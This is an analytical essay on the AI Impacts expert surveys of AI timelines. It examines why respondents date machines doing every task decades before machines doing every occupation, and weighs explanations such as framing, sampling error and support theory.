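# What contradictory milestone dates imply about how much AI timeline surveys can tell us

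## The surveys, the milestones and the order they should follow

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence venues estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work, and how good or bad the results will be. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the paper on the first round was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

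Two of the questions concern the end point of automation. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For full automation of labor (FAOL), they estimate when machines could take over every occupation, again doing the work better and more cheaply. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and FAOL an even chance only by 2116, and the other rounds show a gap in the same direction. These dates seem contradictory, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Whether the gap discredits the dates depends partly on how the survey produces them.

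### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts collects the names of everyone who published at certain venues in a given year, rather than picking experts by reputation, and writes to each person whose address it can find. In 2022 the venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML; since 2023 they have been five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses in 2023, or 15%, answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered each person $50 for a survey that takes about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have little reason to respond more often than others.

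The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), had a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press, the people who ran the survey think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey recruits. The respondents are also experts on AI, not on forecasting, and only 7.6% of those surveyed in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive.

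Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. At each stage the software randomly assigns each person one of several questions, or one of several versions of a question, so most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because the assignment is random, the people who receive a given question are an unbiased sample of everyone who took part.

Each timing question produces three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents are given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years, while the other half are given the years and supply the probabilities. For example, someone in the first half might answer that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These answers are three points on a graph of probability against time.

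Before using the points, the analysts throw out answers in which the probability falls over time, because an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. In 2023 they dropped 555 such answers from 206 people. They kept answers of "never", which they entered as 100 million years.

They then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers with two parameters. It starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%. For each respondent, a program searches for the two parameters that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve's. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, notes that a two-parameter curve can pass through two points but in general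 not three, and that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. He also tried curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed, so the date gap does not come from this step.

The last step turns many curves into one, the aggregate forecast. For each year *t* the analysts take the plain average of the individual probabilities:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

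If three respondents' curves stood at 80%, 60% and 10% in 2047, the aggregate for that year would be 50%. The 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses one half. It need not be the even-odds year of any actual respondent, and it is not the average of their even-odds years. That second average would be useless here, because a few answers of "never" would swamp it: among those who supplied years for FAOL, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. (Other ways of combining the curves exist, and they give somewhat different dates.)

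The narrow band around the line in published graphs of the aggregate is easy to misread. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is thin because there were more than a thousand answers. Adamczewski shows that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

### Every task and every occupation

The definition of HLMI that respondents saw requires that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than people. Respondents were to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as "being accepted as a jury member". The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

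Under the FAOL definition, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people, with the same exception for jury members and the same instruction about feasibility. Full automation of labor arrives once every occupation meets this test. Whichever job one picks, "machines could be built to carry out the task", and they would beat human workers on both quality and cost.

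The instruction about feasibility matters because readers often take FAOL to mean that machines have replaced everybody, which would come later than machines being able to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". The questionnaire rules out that reading, though some respondents may have made the same mistake despite the definition.

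Now suppose that HLMI arrives in some year. Machines can then do every task better and more cheaply than people. If the work of a surgeon or a shop assistant is made up of tasks, machines can do all of the surgeon's work and all of the shop assistant's, and likewise for every other occupation. So FAOL has arrived too, in that year or before it. Every possible future with HLMI by year *t* is also a future with FAOL by year *t*, and a set of futures cannot be less probable than a set it contains. Hence, for every year,

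P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

On a graph, the FAOL curve must never run below the HLMI curve, so it must reach 50% in the same year or earlier. FAOL could come first if some tasks belong to no occupation and turn out to be the hardest. The survey results have the opposite order. The aggregate forecast for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, when the aggregate for FAOL is still below 20%. In Adamczewski's table of the original method's results, FAOL reaches 20% only in 2051. Forecasts that date a milestone later than another milestone that implies it contain an ordering violation.

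The argument depends on the premise that an occupation consists only of tasks, which one can doubt. Someone may take "task" to mean a short, separable piece of work, such as reading a scan or drafting a letter. A job also involves deciding which pieces of work need doing, fitting them together, and coping with the unexpected. If none of that counts as a task, machines could do every task and still be unable to do the job, and a later date for occupations would be consistent.

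But the wording gives this reading little support. The phrase "every task" sets no upper limit on a task's size, and deciding what to do next is something human workers do, which machines either can or cannot do better. The FAOL definition even uses the word "task" for the work of a whole occupation. It also requires only that machines "could be built", which is if anything an easier condition to meet than HLMI's requirement that machines "can accomplish" the tasks. Grace and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the inequality above, writing that achieving HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close." Even "being close" is hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years.

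The inequality compares two probabilities under the same background assumptions, but only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A respondent who feared a collapse of research could therefore consistently give FAOL a somewhat lower probability. With that reservation, Adamczewski treats the two as versions of one question, which should in principle get one answer.

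### What two separate groups can contradict

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so the 2047 date for HLMI and the 2116 date for FAOL came from different people. The analysed answers number 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, which together are fewer than the 2,778 people who took part. The contradiction is between the averages of the two groups, and no individual is shown to have contradicted himself. The analysts had no way to screen for it, because nobody had given both an HLMI date and an FAOL date. They could delete a person whose probabilities fell over time, because one person had given all three numbers.

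Respondents were assigned to the groups at random. With groups of this size, chance might have given the FAOL question slightly more sceptical respondents, but not enough to explain a gap of seven decades. Few people dropped out after assignment. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90%. The groups differed in what they read, which included the definitions and the questions and instructions around them.

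Because respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, the results also imply something about individuals, though not about any particular one. Suppose each respondent had answered both questions, each as if the other did not exist. If everyone had given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, the average for FAOL would also have been at least as high. The two random groups estimate these averages, and the average for FAOL is lower, so some respondents would have given HLMI the higher probability. The figures for 2047 give a rough minimum for how many. The averages differ by more than 30 percentage points, and one person's two answers can differ by at most 100. Setting aside sampling error and the imperfect curves, more than three in ten respondents would therefore have to put HLMI above FAOL for that year, and the true share could be far larger.

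This still doesn't show that three researchers in ten believe a contradiction. People who saw the two questions side by side might change one of their answers, or might explain that by "task" they had meant something small. The survey didn't record which they would do. Adamczewski says purists might prefer to call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", since the answers vary with the questions as well as with the experts.

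To judge how bad that is for the survey, we need to distinguish coherence, accuracy and evidential weight. Coherence concerns only how forecasts fit with one another. Suppose a family needs to know when their new house will be finished so they can give notice on their flat. They ask half the building crew when the whole house will be ready, and the answers average June. They ask the other half when the kitchen will be ready, and the answers average September. The house can't be finished before its kitchen, so the two averages are incoherent.

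Accuracy concerns how forecasts fit with what happens. If the crew finishes everything in the first week of July, June was a good estimate and September a poor one, and nothing in the clash itself could have told the family which to trust. A crew that said "January" to both questions would have been coherent and half a year out. (With probabilities the comparison takes more work, since a single outcome seldom refutes a 50% chance.)

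Evidential weight is how far the answers should move the family from what they believed before. If they had no idea whether the job would take months or years, they have learned a good deal, even though they can't yet book the removal van. If they already have a schedule from an architect whose schedules usually hold, the crew's answers should hardly change their view. Incoherence is a warning that something other than the state of the building affected at least one set of answers, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

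The dispute over ESPAI is about the last of these. Critics argue that if a seemingly unimportant wording change shifts the date by decades, the researchers have no settled opinion for a survey to measure, and the median gives little information about when either milestone will come. Defenders, including AI Impacts, answer that errors can partly cancel across a large group, and that rough estimates from many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses policy would otherwise rest on.

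## All tasks versus all occupations in four surveys, 2016 to 2024

The gap of 69 years in the 2023 results is one of four, which range from 56 to 104 years.

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and Portfolio.hu still gives that year. Grace and colleagues now give 2060, because they changed the code a little and improved the data cleaning between surveys. The dates below for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys come from their 2025 journal paper, and those for the 2024 survey come from Portfolio.hu's account of the results.

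### Four pairs of dates

In 2016, 352 researchers took part. Their answers gave HLMI an even chance by 2061 and FAOL an even chance by 2136.

Between June and August 2022, 738 people answered a very similar questionnaire. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, to 2164. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 questionnaire had later dates in the newer surveys. So did three of the four occupations (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson), though the date for AI researchers' own job moved earlier. The HLMI date reflects almost none of these delays, even though HLMI covers every task. This suggests that few people worked out an HLMI date by going through tasks one at a time, although the answers aren't strictly inconsistent, since a delay to an early task need not delay the last one.

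AI Impacts ran the next survey in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had launched within the previous year. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. AI Impacts wrote in its blog summary that the expected time to human-level performance had "dropped 1-5 decades". The range is that wide because it covers both questions.

AI Impacts had recruited from six venues that year instead of two, which could have caused the falls, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. To check whether the falls could be noise, they used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after trimming the most extreme answers. Among respondents who supplied years, both falls were statistically significant (p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL).

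The fourth survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, the team wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing those from people invited by mistake. Respondents now gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and FAOL the same chance by 2098.

### Smaller in years, larger in proportion

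The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts and include everyone in the survey, even people who saw neither question. The last four columns are calculated from the dates, with each wait counted from the calendar year of the survey.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI 50% date | FAOL 50% date | Gap in years | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
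| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45 | 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

The choice of convention makes little difference. Using 2059 instead of 2060 makes the gap for 2022 105 years and the ratio 3.8. The last survey took place in December, so one could also count its waits from the start of 2025, which would raise its ratio to 4.3.

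The gap in years between HLMI and FAOL has nearly halved since 2022, but the ratio between the two waits doesn't suggest that researchers' answers are becoming more consistent. Between 2022 and 2024 the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 18, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 74. Both roughly halved, so the difference between them did too, while the ratio stayed near four. Researchers who always expected FAOL to take four times as long as HLMI would produce the same narrowing without becoming any more consistent.

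Whether to look at the years or at the ratio depends on what one thinks the respondents have in mind. Suppose they believe that some fixed stretch of extra work separates the last task from the last occupation. Then the gap in years should stay the same as HLMI gets closer, and the 104 years of 2022 would have put the FAOL date in the 2024 survey at 2146. The actual date was 2098. Now suppose that they think in proportions, so that whatever they expect for HLMI, they expect FAOL to take about 3.7 times as long. That would have given a gap of 49 years in 2024, and the actual gap was 56. Since 2022, then, the proportional account has fitted much better than the fixed one. (Neither fits the change from 2016 to 2022, when the two dates moved in opposite directions.)

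The ratio has grown only slightly since 2022, and the next survey could easily reverse that growth. We can say more confidently that the answers show no sign of getting proportionally closer. Someone who was 30 at the time of the last survey would be 48 at the HLMI date and 104 at the FAOL date.

### The 10% dates and the raw answers

The gap might arise only because people are bad at thinking about the distant future. One respondent writes 50 years and another 200, and neither has much reason for the number. If so, answers to the two questions should agree about the near future.

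The 2023 aggregate forecasts already differed at the 10% mark, which HLMI reached in 2027 and FAOL in 2037. That ten-year gap is much smaller than the 69-year gap at the 50% mark, but the two are similar in proportion. Counting from 2023, the waits to 10% are 4 and 14 years, so the FAOL wait is about 3.5 times as long, compared with 3.9 times at 50%. Because the HLMI wait is so short, rounding alone could put the ratio at 10% anywhere between 3 and 4. Even so, the FAOL curve looks roughly like the HLMI curve stretched along the time axis from the start.

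The raw answers also put FAOL later than HLMI. Adamczewski reports a median wait of 70 years for FAOL among respondents who supplied years, while Grace and colleagues give 17 years for HLMI in the same format. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a plain median and the second comes from an aggregate forecast, but the first is about four times the second. Because the 70 is a median, a few people who wrote "never" can't account for the long FAOL wait.

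The same survey allows a third estimate of when machines will match people, which uses neither definition. Respondents named the area of AI in which they had worked longest and estimated how much of the remaining distance to human-level performance it had covered since they started. If someone started ten years ago and thinks the area has covered a third of that distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. Grace and colleagues applied this calculation to the responses, ignoring any acceleration, and the median was 19 years. They describe this as not vastly different from the 24 years for HLMI, and as much earlier than the 93 for FAOL.

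This gives the HLMI date some support, because people answered without having to picture a world in which machines can do everything. But the support is weaker than it appears. The projection concerns one area at a time, and HLMI requires machines to succeed at every task, including those in the slowest area. If a typical area needs 19 years, the slowest may need far longer. However, most respondents reported that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and a calculation that ignores acceleration tends to give dates that are too late. These two errors shift the date in opposite directions, and the answers don't show which is larger.

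Respondents disagreed about both milestones, often by many decades, but few seem to have realised how much. When AI Impacts asked 671 people how far they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

Part of the disagreement is geographic. In the 2023 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. That is a large difference for experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. The difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates is six times as large, even though it is between groups that AI Impacts formed at random.

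### Why the gap is not sampling error

Random groups always differ a little by chance, but we can set an upper limit on how much this matters without knowing anything about the individual answers.

Take the year 2047, in which the HLMI forecast stands at 50% and the FAOL forecast below 20%. Every respondent's curve gives some probability between 0 and 100% for that year. The answers are as spread out as they can be if half the group says 0 and the other half says 100, and then their standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average of the whole population, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. That is at most 1.2 points for the 1,714 HLMI answers of 2023 and 1.8 for the 774 FAOL answers. For the difference between the two averages it is at most

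√(50²/1,714 + 50²/774) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The observed difference is more than 30 points, or about 14 times the largest possible standard error. Researchers commonly treat a difference of two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance, so chance can be disregarded as an explanation here.

The other surveys add to this, but repetition alone is limited evidence, since luck would make FAOL come later in all four surveys one time in sixteen. The change in the gap as the sample grew is stronger evidence. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, so a gap that came from luck should have shrunk to about half. It fell by only a third in years, while both waits were falling anyway, and it didn't shrink at all relative to the waits.

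A low response rate can't explain the gap either. If people with short timelines were more likely to respond, random assignment would have spread them across both groups, and their answers would have made both dates earlier.

Chance may well explain some of the gap's movement from one survey to the next, because the FAOL curve is so flat. The 2023 forecast for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and takes another 65 years to reach 50%. On that stretch, a shift of one percentage point in average opinion moves the date by more than two years. The HLMI curve rises 40 points between 2027 and 2047, so the same shift moves its date by about half a year. A standard error of 1.8 points therefore amounts to about four years on the FAOL date. For a group of 100 people, the standard error could be as much as 5 points, or more than ten years if the curve were equally flat. The 2016 and 2022 surveys were much smaller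 than the one in 2023, so the move of the FAOL date from 2136 to 2164 may reflect a rather small change in opinion, and part of it may be due to chance.

Repeating the survey also can't show whether the gap comes from the wording of the questions or from what respondents believe. Grace and colleagues describe the first three surveys as very similar. If something in the FAOL questions makes people give later dates, it was present each time and would have had the same effect. The four results are therefore not four separate pieces of evidence that occupations will take longer than tasks. They do show that the gap is stable, since it persisted through the arrival of ChatGPT and a large fall in both dates.

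### From "framing effect" to "differences"

The people who ran the surveys have become more cautious about what to call the gap. On its 2023 results page, AI Impacts introduces the two questions as ways of asking when human-level performance will arrive. On that view, both questions are about the same event, and any disagreement between the answers is a framing effect.

The January 2024 preprint contains signs of a change of mind. At the end of the passage on FAOL, Grace and colleagues refer to a discussion titled "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL", but the section that follows is titled "Differences between HLMI and FAOL". Somebody seems to have changed the heading and missed the cross-reference. In the October 2025 journal version, the heading and cross-reference match, and both refer to differences.

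The explanation changed less than the heading. Both versions include the admission "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Both also say that, insofar as HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect. They differ on why the two might not be the same event. The preprint calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable", while the journal version says participants may "think of these as less closely connected". The journal version's remark is more relevant to interpreting a survey because it concerns what respondents had in mind rather than what the words mean.

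The journal version also lists fewer possible causes. It keeps two differences between the sets of questions that anyone can check: the HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted, and the particular occupations that only the FAOL respondents considered first. It drops two suggestions about misreading that the preprint had based on experience of testing the questions. These were that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", and that they confuse feasibility with adoption.

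If the gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is a framing effect, at least one of the dates is a poor measure of what the field believes. If respondents took the questions to be about two different events, both dates could accurately reflect their opinions, and the mistake would be to read them as forecasts of the same event. Grace and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and the fourth survey did not settle the matter. According to Portfolio.hu, its authors still find it unclear why the gap is so large, and think the different definitions and questions may explain part of it.

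Other writers have kept the older description. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review, lists the gap among the framing effects in expert surveys, but it describes HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is not ESPAI's definition. Under the review's wording, there would be no contradiction, and we should expect a later date for FAOL, because machines could match an ordinary worker in most professions decades before they outdid everyone in all of them.

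## One occupation compared with every task, and the explanations offered

Everyone who answered the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could take over four present-day jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They had then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire list the same four jobs in the same order. We can use these answers to compare HLMI with one job at a time, which rules out some explanations of the gap and narrows others.

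### The AI researcher's own job

If HLMI implies that machines can do every job, nobody should date the automation of AI research later than HLMI. This is a sharper test than the comparison with FAOL, because respondents only have to think about one occupation, their own. To date FAOL, they have to work out which job in the whole economy will be automated last, and they might add decades to allow for some difficult job they haven't thought of.

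The table shows the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Half the respondents gave the years and the other half gave the probabilities.

| Milestone | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
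| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Respondents who gave years put the automation of the AI researcher's job ten years after HLMI. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, about half of them in each format, so chance could produce a difference of that size. The probabilities differ more, with respondents giving HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and the automation of AI research 1%. Because of a typing error, the HLMI question also asked about 40 years where the others asked about 50. This strengthens the comparison, because HLMI got a 30% chance within 40 years and AI research only 10% within 50.

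The aggregate forecasts are further apart than the medians because averaging the curves gives weight to people who expect the job of AI researcher to last for centuries. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks the 2016 forecasts down by where respondents studied as undergraduates. Those from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years and the automation of AI research a 50% chance within 109, while those from North America gave 74 and about 124 years. The order is wrong within each region, so mixing optimists with pessimists did not create it. The Asian group also put AI research five years after FAOL, although FAOL includes it.

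In the 2016 survey, the other three jobs had earlier dates than HLMI, as they should. The aggregate 50% dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, compared with 2061 for HLMI.

In a chart of the 2023 forecasts, Grace and colleagues place both the surgeon and the AI researcher after HLMI, which is supposed to include both jobs. The surgeon had come before HLMI in earlier forecasts, but the forecast for HLMI then moved earlier by more than the forecast for surgeons did. Among respondents who supplied years, the average wait for HLMI (leaving out the most extreme answers) fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023. The wait for surgeons fell by 5.9 years, and the wait for truck drivers didn't fall. The wait for AI researchers fell by 21.8 years, so that job was probably even further behind HLMI in 2022 than in 2023.

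The contradiction therefore doesn't depend on the FAOL question, since it also appears with a single job that the respondents know firsthand. But that job accounts for only part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In the 2016 medians, the AI researcher milestone comes 10 years after HLMI, and FAOL comes 40 years after that, so we may need more than one explanation.

### What counts as a task, and what counts as every

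The wording of the questions gives little support to reading "task" as a short, separable piece of work, but the answers fit that reading fairly well. Truck driving is close to one long, well-defined task, and respondents gave it a much earlier date than HLMI. They gave AI research, which involves a lot of deciding what to do next, a later date than HLMI.

In 2023 the survey included several pieces of AI research as separate tasks. One was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study that would help answer it, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human help. Respondents dated this task before HLMI, along with replicating a published machine-learning paper and fine-tuning a language model, but they dated the researcher's job after HLMI. It is reasonable to expect the paper before the job, because a researcher also has to choose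 the question and notice when a project is going nowhere, and a paper that a conference would accept needn't be better than what the best people write. But putting HLMI between the paper and the job makes sense only if a respondent forgets this other work or doesn't count it as a task.

AI research currently shows that a job can continue to exist after machines take over most of its tasks. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), public evidence suggests that the leading companies are close to fully handing off the execution of AI research and development to machines. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its work at or above level 3 on a scale from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where it is fully autonomous. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. These are the companies' own estimates, and both leave room for people,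 because level 3 means only that the AI collaborates and OpenAI's ratio still includes human labour.

Alternatively, respondents may have understood "task" as intended but read "every" loosely, as people do when they say that everybody has a phone. They could reasonably expect AI to manage most tasks decades before it can do the last job. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. HLMI is much harder to reach because it includes physical work, allows no exceptions, and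 requires more than the "minimally sufficient quality" assumed in that projection.

One inconclusive sign that some respondents read "every" loosely is that the 2023 chart places solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, after HLMI. This would mean that machines could do every task before they could do this one, a contradiction that doesn't involve an occupation. However, machines could be better than people at everything people do and still fail at a problem that no person can solve.

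The other sign comes from the history of the definition. An earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most professions about as well as a typical person. The designers of the 2016 survey deliberately chose a more demanding definition, and Grace and colleagues wrote that surveys with less demanding ones should give earlier dates. The 2016 date was later, but only somewhat. AI Impacts reports a median of 2057 among those who supplied years, compared with 2035 to 2050 in previous surveys. If respondents had considered the hardest jobs, which people in the occupation group thought would take a century to automate, we would expect a bigger difference. Perhaps they noticed that the definition was demanding but didn't work out how demanding. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, since the surveys also differed in year and sample.

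### The last job to go, and support theory

Asking about the last occupation may push FAOL later by making people think of a difficult job first. The 2016 medians fit this explanation closely, with a 50% chance after 100 years for the named occupation and after 90 for FAOL. (The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues gives 100 for FAOL, which would make the two equal.) Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed averages also fell by similar amounts, 32 years for the last occupation and 38 for FAOL. Many respondents apparently dated FAOL by dating the job they had just named, which is sensible, since labour is fully automatable once the last job is.

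In 2023, 91 respondents named a job in computing or mathematics, 77 one in the natural or social sciences, 56 one in healthcare, 49 one in management, and 39 one in the arts, sport or media. The most common category was therefore the respondents' own field. This counts against the preprint's suggestion that the word "occupations" makes people think of physical work, since automating most programming and science jobs wouldn't require robotic hands as good as a surgeon's.

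A theory from psychology bears on why naming such jobs might change the answer. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

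P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Now divide B into two parts, B₁ and B₂, that can't both be true. The theory's main claim is that

s(B) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂)

Listing the parts can only add support, because it reminds people of possibilities that the general description didn't bring to mind. In one of the experiments, people separately estimated the chances that a death was due to heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause. These estimates added up to more than the estimate for "natural causes" as a whole.

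This predicts the direction seen in the survey if we treat the occupations listed in the questionnaire as ways for FAOL not to have happened yet. FAOL requires every occupation to become automatable, and any one of them, such as surgery, AI research or management, may be the last holdout. Treating the occupations as alternative ways for FAOL to happen would wrongly predict that listing them makes FAOL seem more likely and its date earlier. Suppose someone starts with 10 units of support for FAOL by 2070 and 10 units against, which makes 50%. If thinking about particular holdouts raises the support against to 30, the probability falls to 10/40, or 25%, and the 50% date moves later.

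The theory doesn't predict the size of the effect, though, and the prompt about the last job can't explain why respondents dated the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI, because they gave that date before they saw the prompt. The theory at most permits that result, because its inequality allows a vivid part to have more support than the vague whole. "Machines can't yet do AI research" could therefore seem more likely than "there is some task machines can't yet do".

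The same survey contains another apparent case of this. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), one group's median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. Another group's median probability that this would happen through human inability to control advanced AI, which is only one way it could happen, was 10%. AI Impacts mentions chance as a possible reason, and the groups had only about 150 people each. In 2023, with much larger groups, the difference was small but still in the wrong direction. 47% of respondents gave a probability above 10% on the general question, compared with 51% on the specific one.

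### Disrupted science, adoption and loss of control

A respondent who feared a collapse of research could consistently give FAOL a lower probability, because only the HLMI question ruled such disruption out. We can calculate how much fear it would take. Suppose someone's own answers match the 2023 aggregates for 2047, with 50% for HLMI if science continues and less than 20% for FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

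P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ 50% × P(no disruption by 2047)

The right-hand side is below 20% only if the chance of no disruption is below 40%. So this person would have to think there is a more than 60% chance that some disaster will derail research within 24 years.

The answers about other occupations show no sign of such pessimism. The 2016 respondents who were asked about retail salespeople weren't told to assume undisrupted science either, and they gave that job a 60% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years and 91.5% within 50. People who thought research would probably collapse in the first 20 years would hardly expect so much progress in the following 30 years. The missing assumption may explain a few percentage points of the difference in 2047, but not 30 points.

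Respondents might also have been thinking of adoption, despite the instructions. The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to actual workers, and AI Impacts seems to have thought the confusion likely, since its 2022 questionnaire repeated the reminder about feasibility in the last-occupation question. But if legal barriers and public acceptance caused the late dates, we would expect the latest dates for licensed and safety-critical work, such as truck driving and surgery. Instead, in both 2016 and 2023, respondents gave the latest date of the four occupations to AI researchers, who need no licence and work for the companies most eager to automate. Thoughts of adoption may well have added some years to FAOL, but they are a poor explanation for the late date given to AI researchers.

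Jakub Growiec, an economist who writes about existential risk from AI, suggests that some researchers may be avoiding the thought of an AI takeover when they put full automation in the next century. He argues that automating all tasks includes automating every decision, from running a firm to political strategy, and so means that AI has taken over. Many researchers instead see AI as a tool that people control. Growiec doesn't think people could keep the top jobs for long once machines could do them, because a firm with a human chief executive would be slower than its automated competitors and might be driven out of the market. He therefore thinks that the FAOL dates, rather than the HLMI dates, are unreliable, and that FAOL should come only slightly after HLMI.

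His point about decisions applies to HLMI at least as much as to FAOL, since "every task" includes decisions too. It explains the gap only if the word "occupations" makes people think of bosses and politicians and the word "tasks" doesn't. That is possible, but management was only the fourth most common category among the last jobs, with about half as many mentions as computing.

There is also some evidence that AI researchers can imagine their own work being automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees were a small, selected group, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.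 In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Reluctance to imagine automation could be more common among academics, although their scepticism about explosive growth may just as well be an honest opinion.

### Which explanations would leave both dates standing

Both dates could be right if respondents expected science to break down, because the dates would then answer questions with different conditions. Both could also be right if "task" meant something smaller than a job, but then it would be a mistake to use 2047 as the date by which machines can replace an AI researcher.

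Under the other explanations, at least one date is wrong as an answer to the question as written. Someone who reads "every task" as "most tasks" has still made a forecast, but for an easier milestone, and someone who thinks of adoption when dating FAOL has made one for a later milestone. These answers are informative if we can find out what people meant. But if a respondent forgot the hardest work, gave too much weight to a job that had just come to mind, or shied away from a conclusion, the date is a poor forecast of any milestone.

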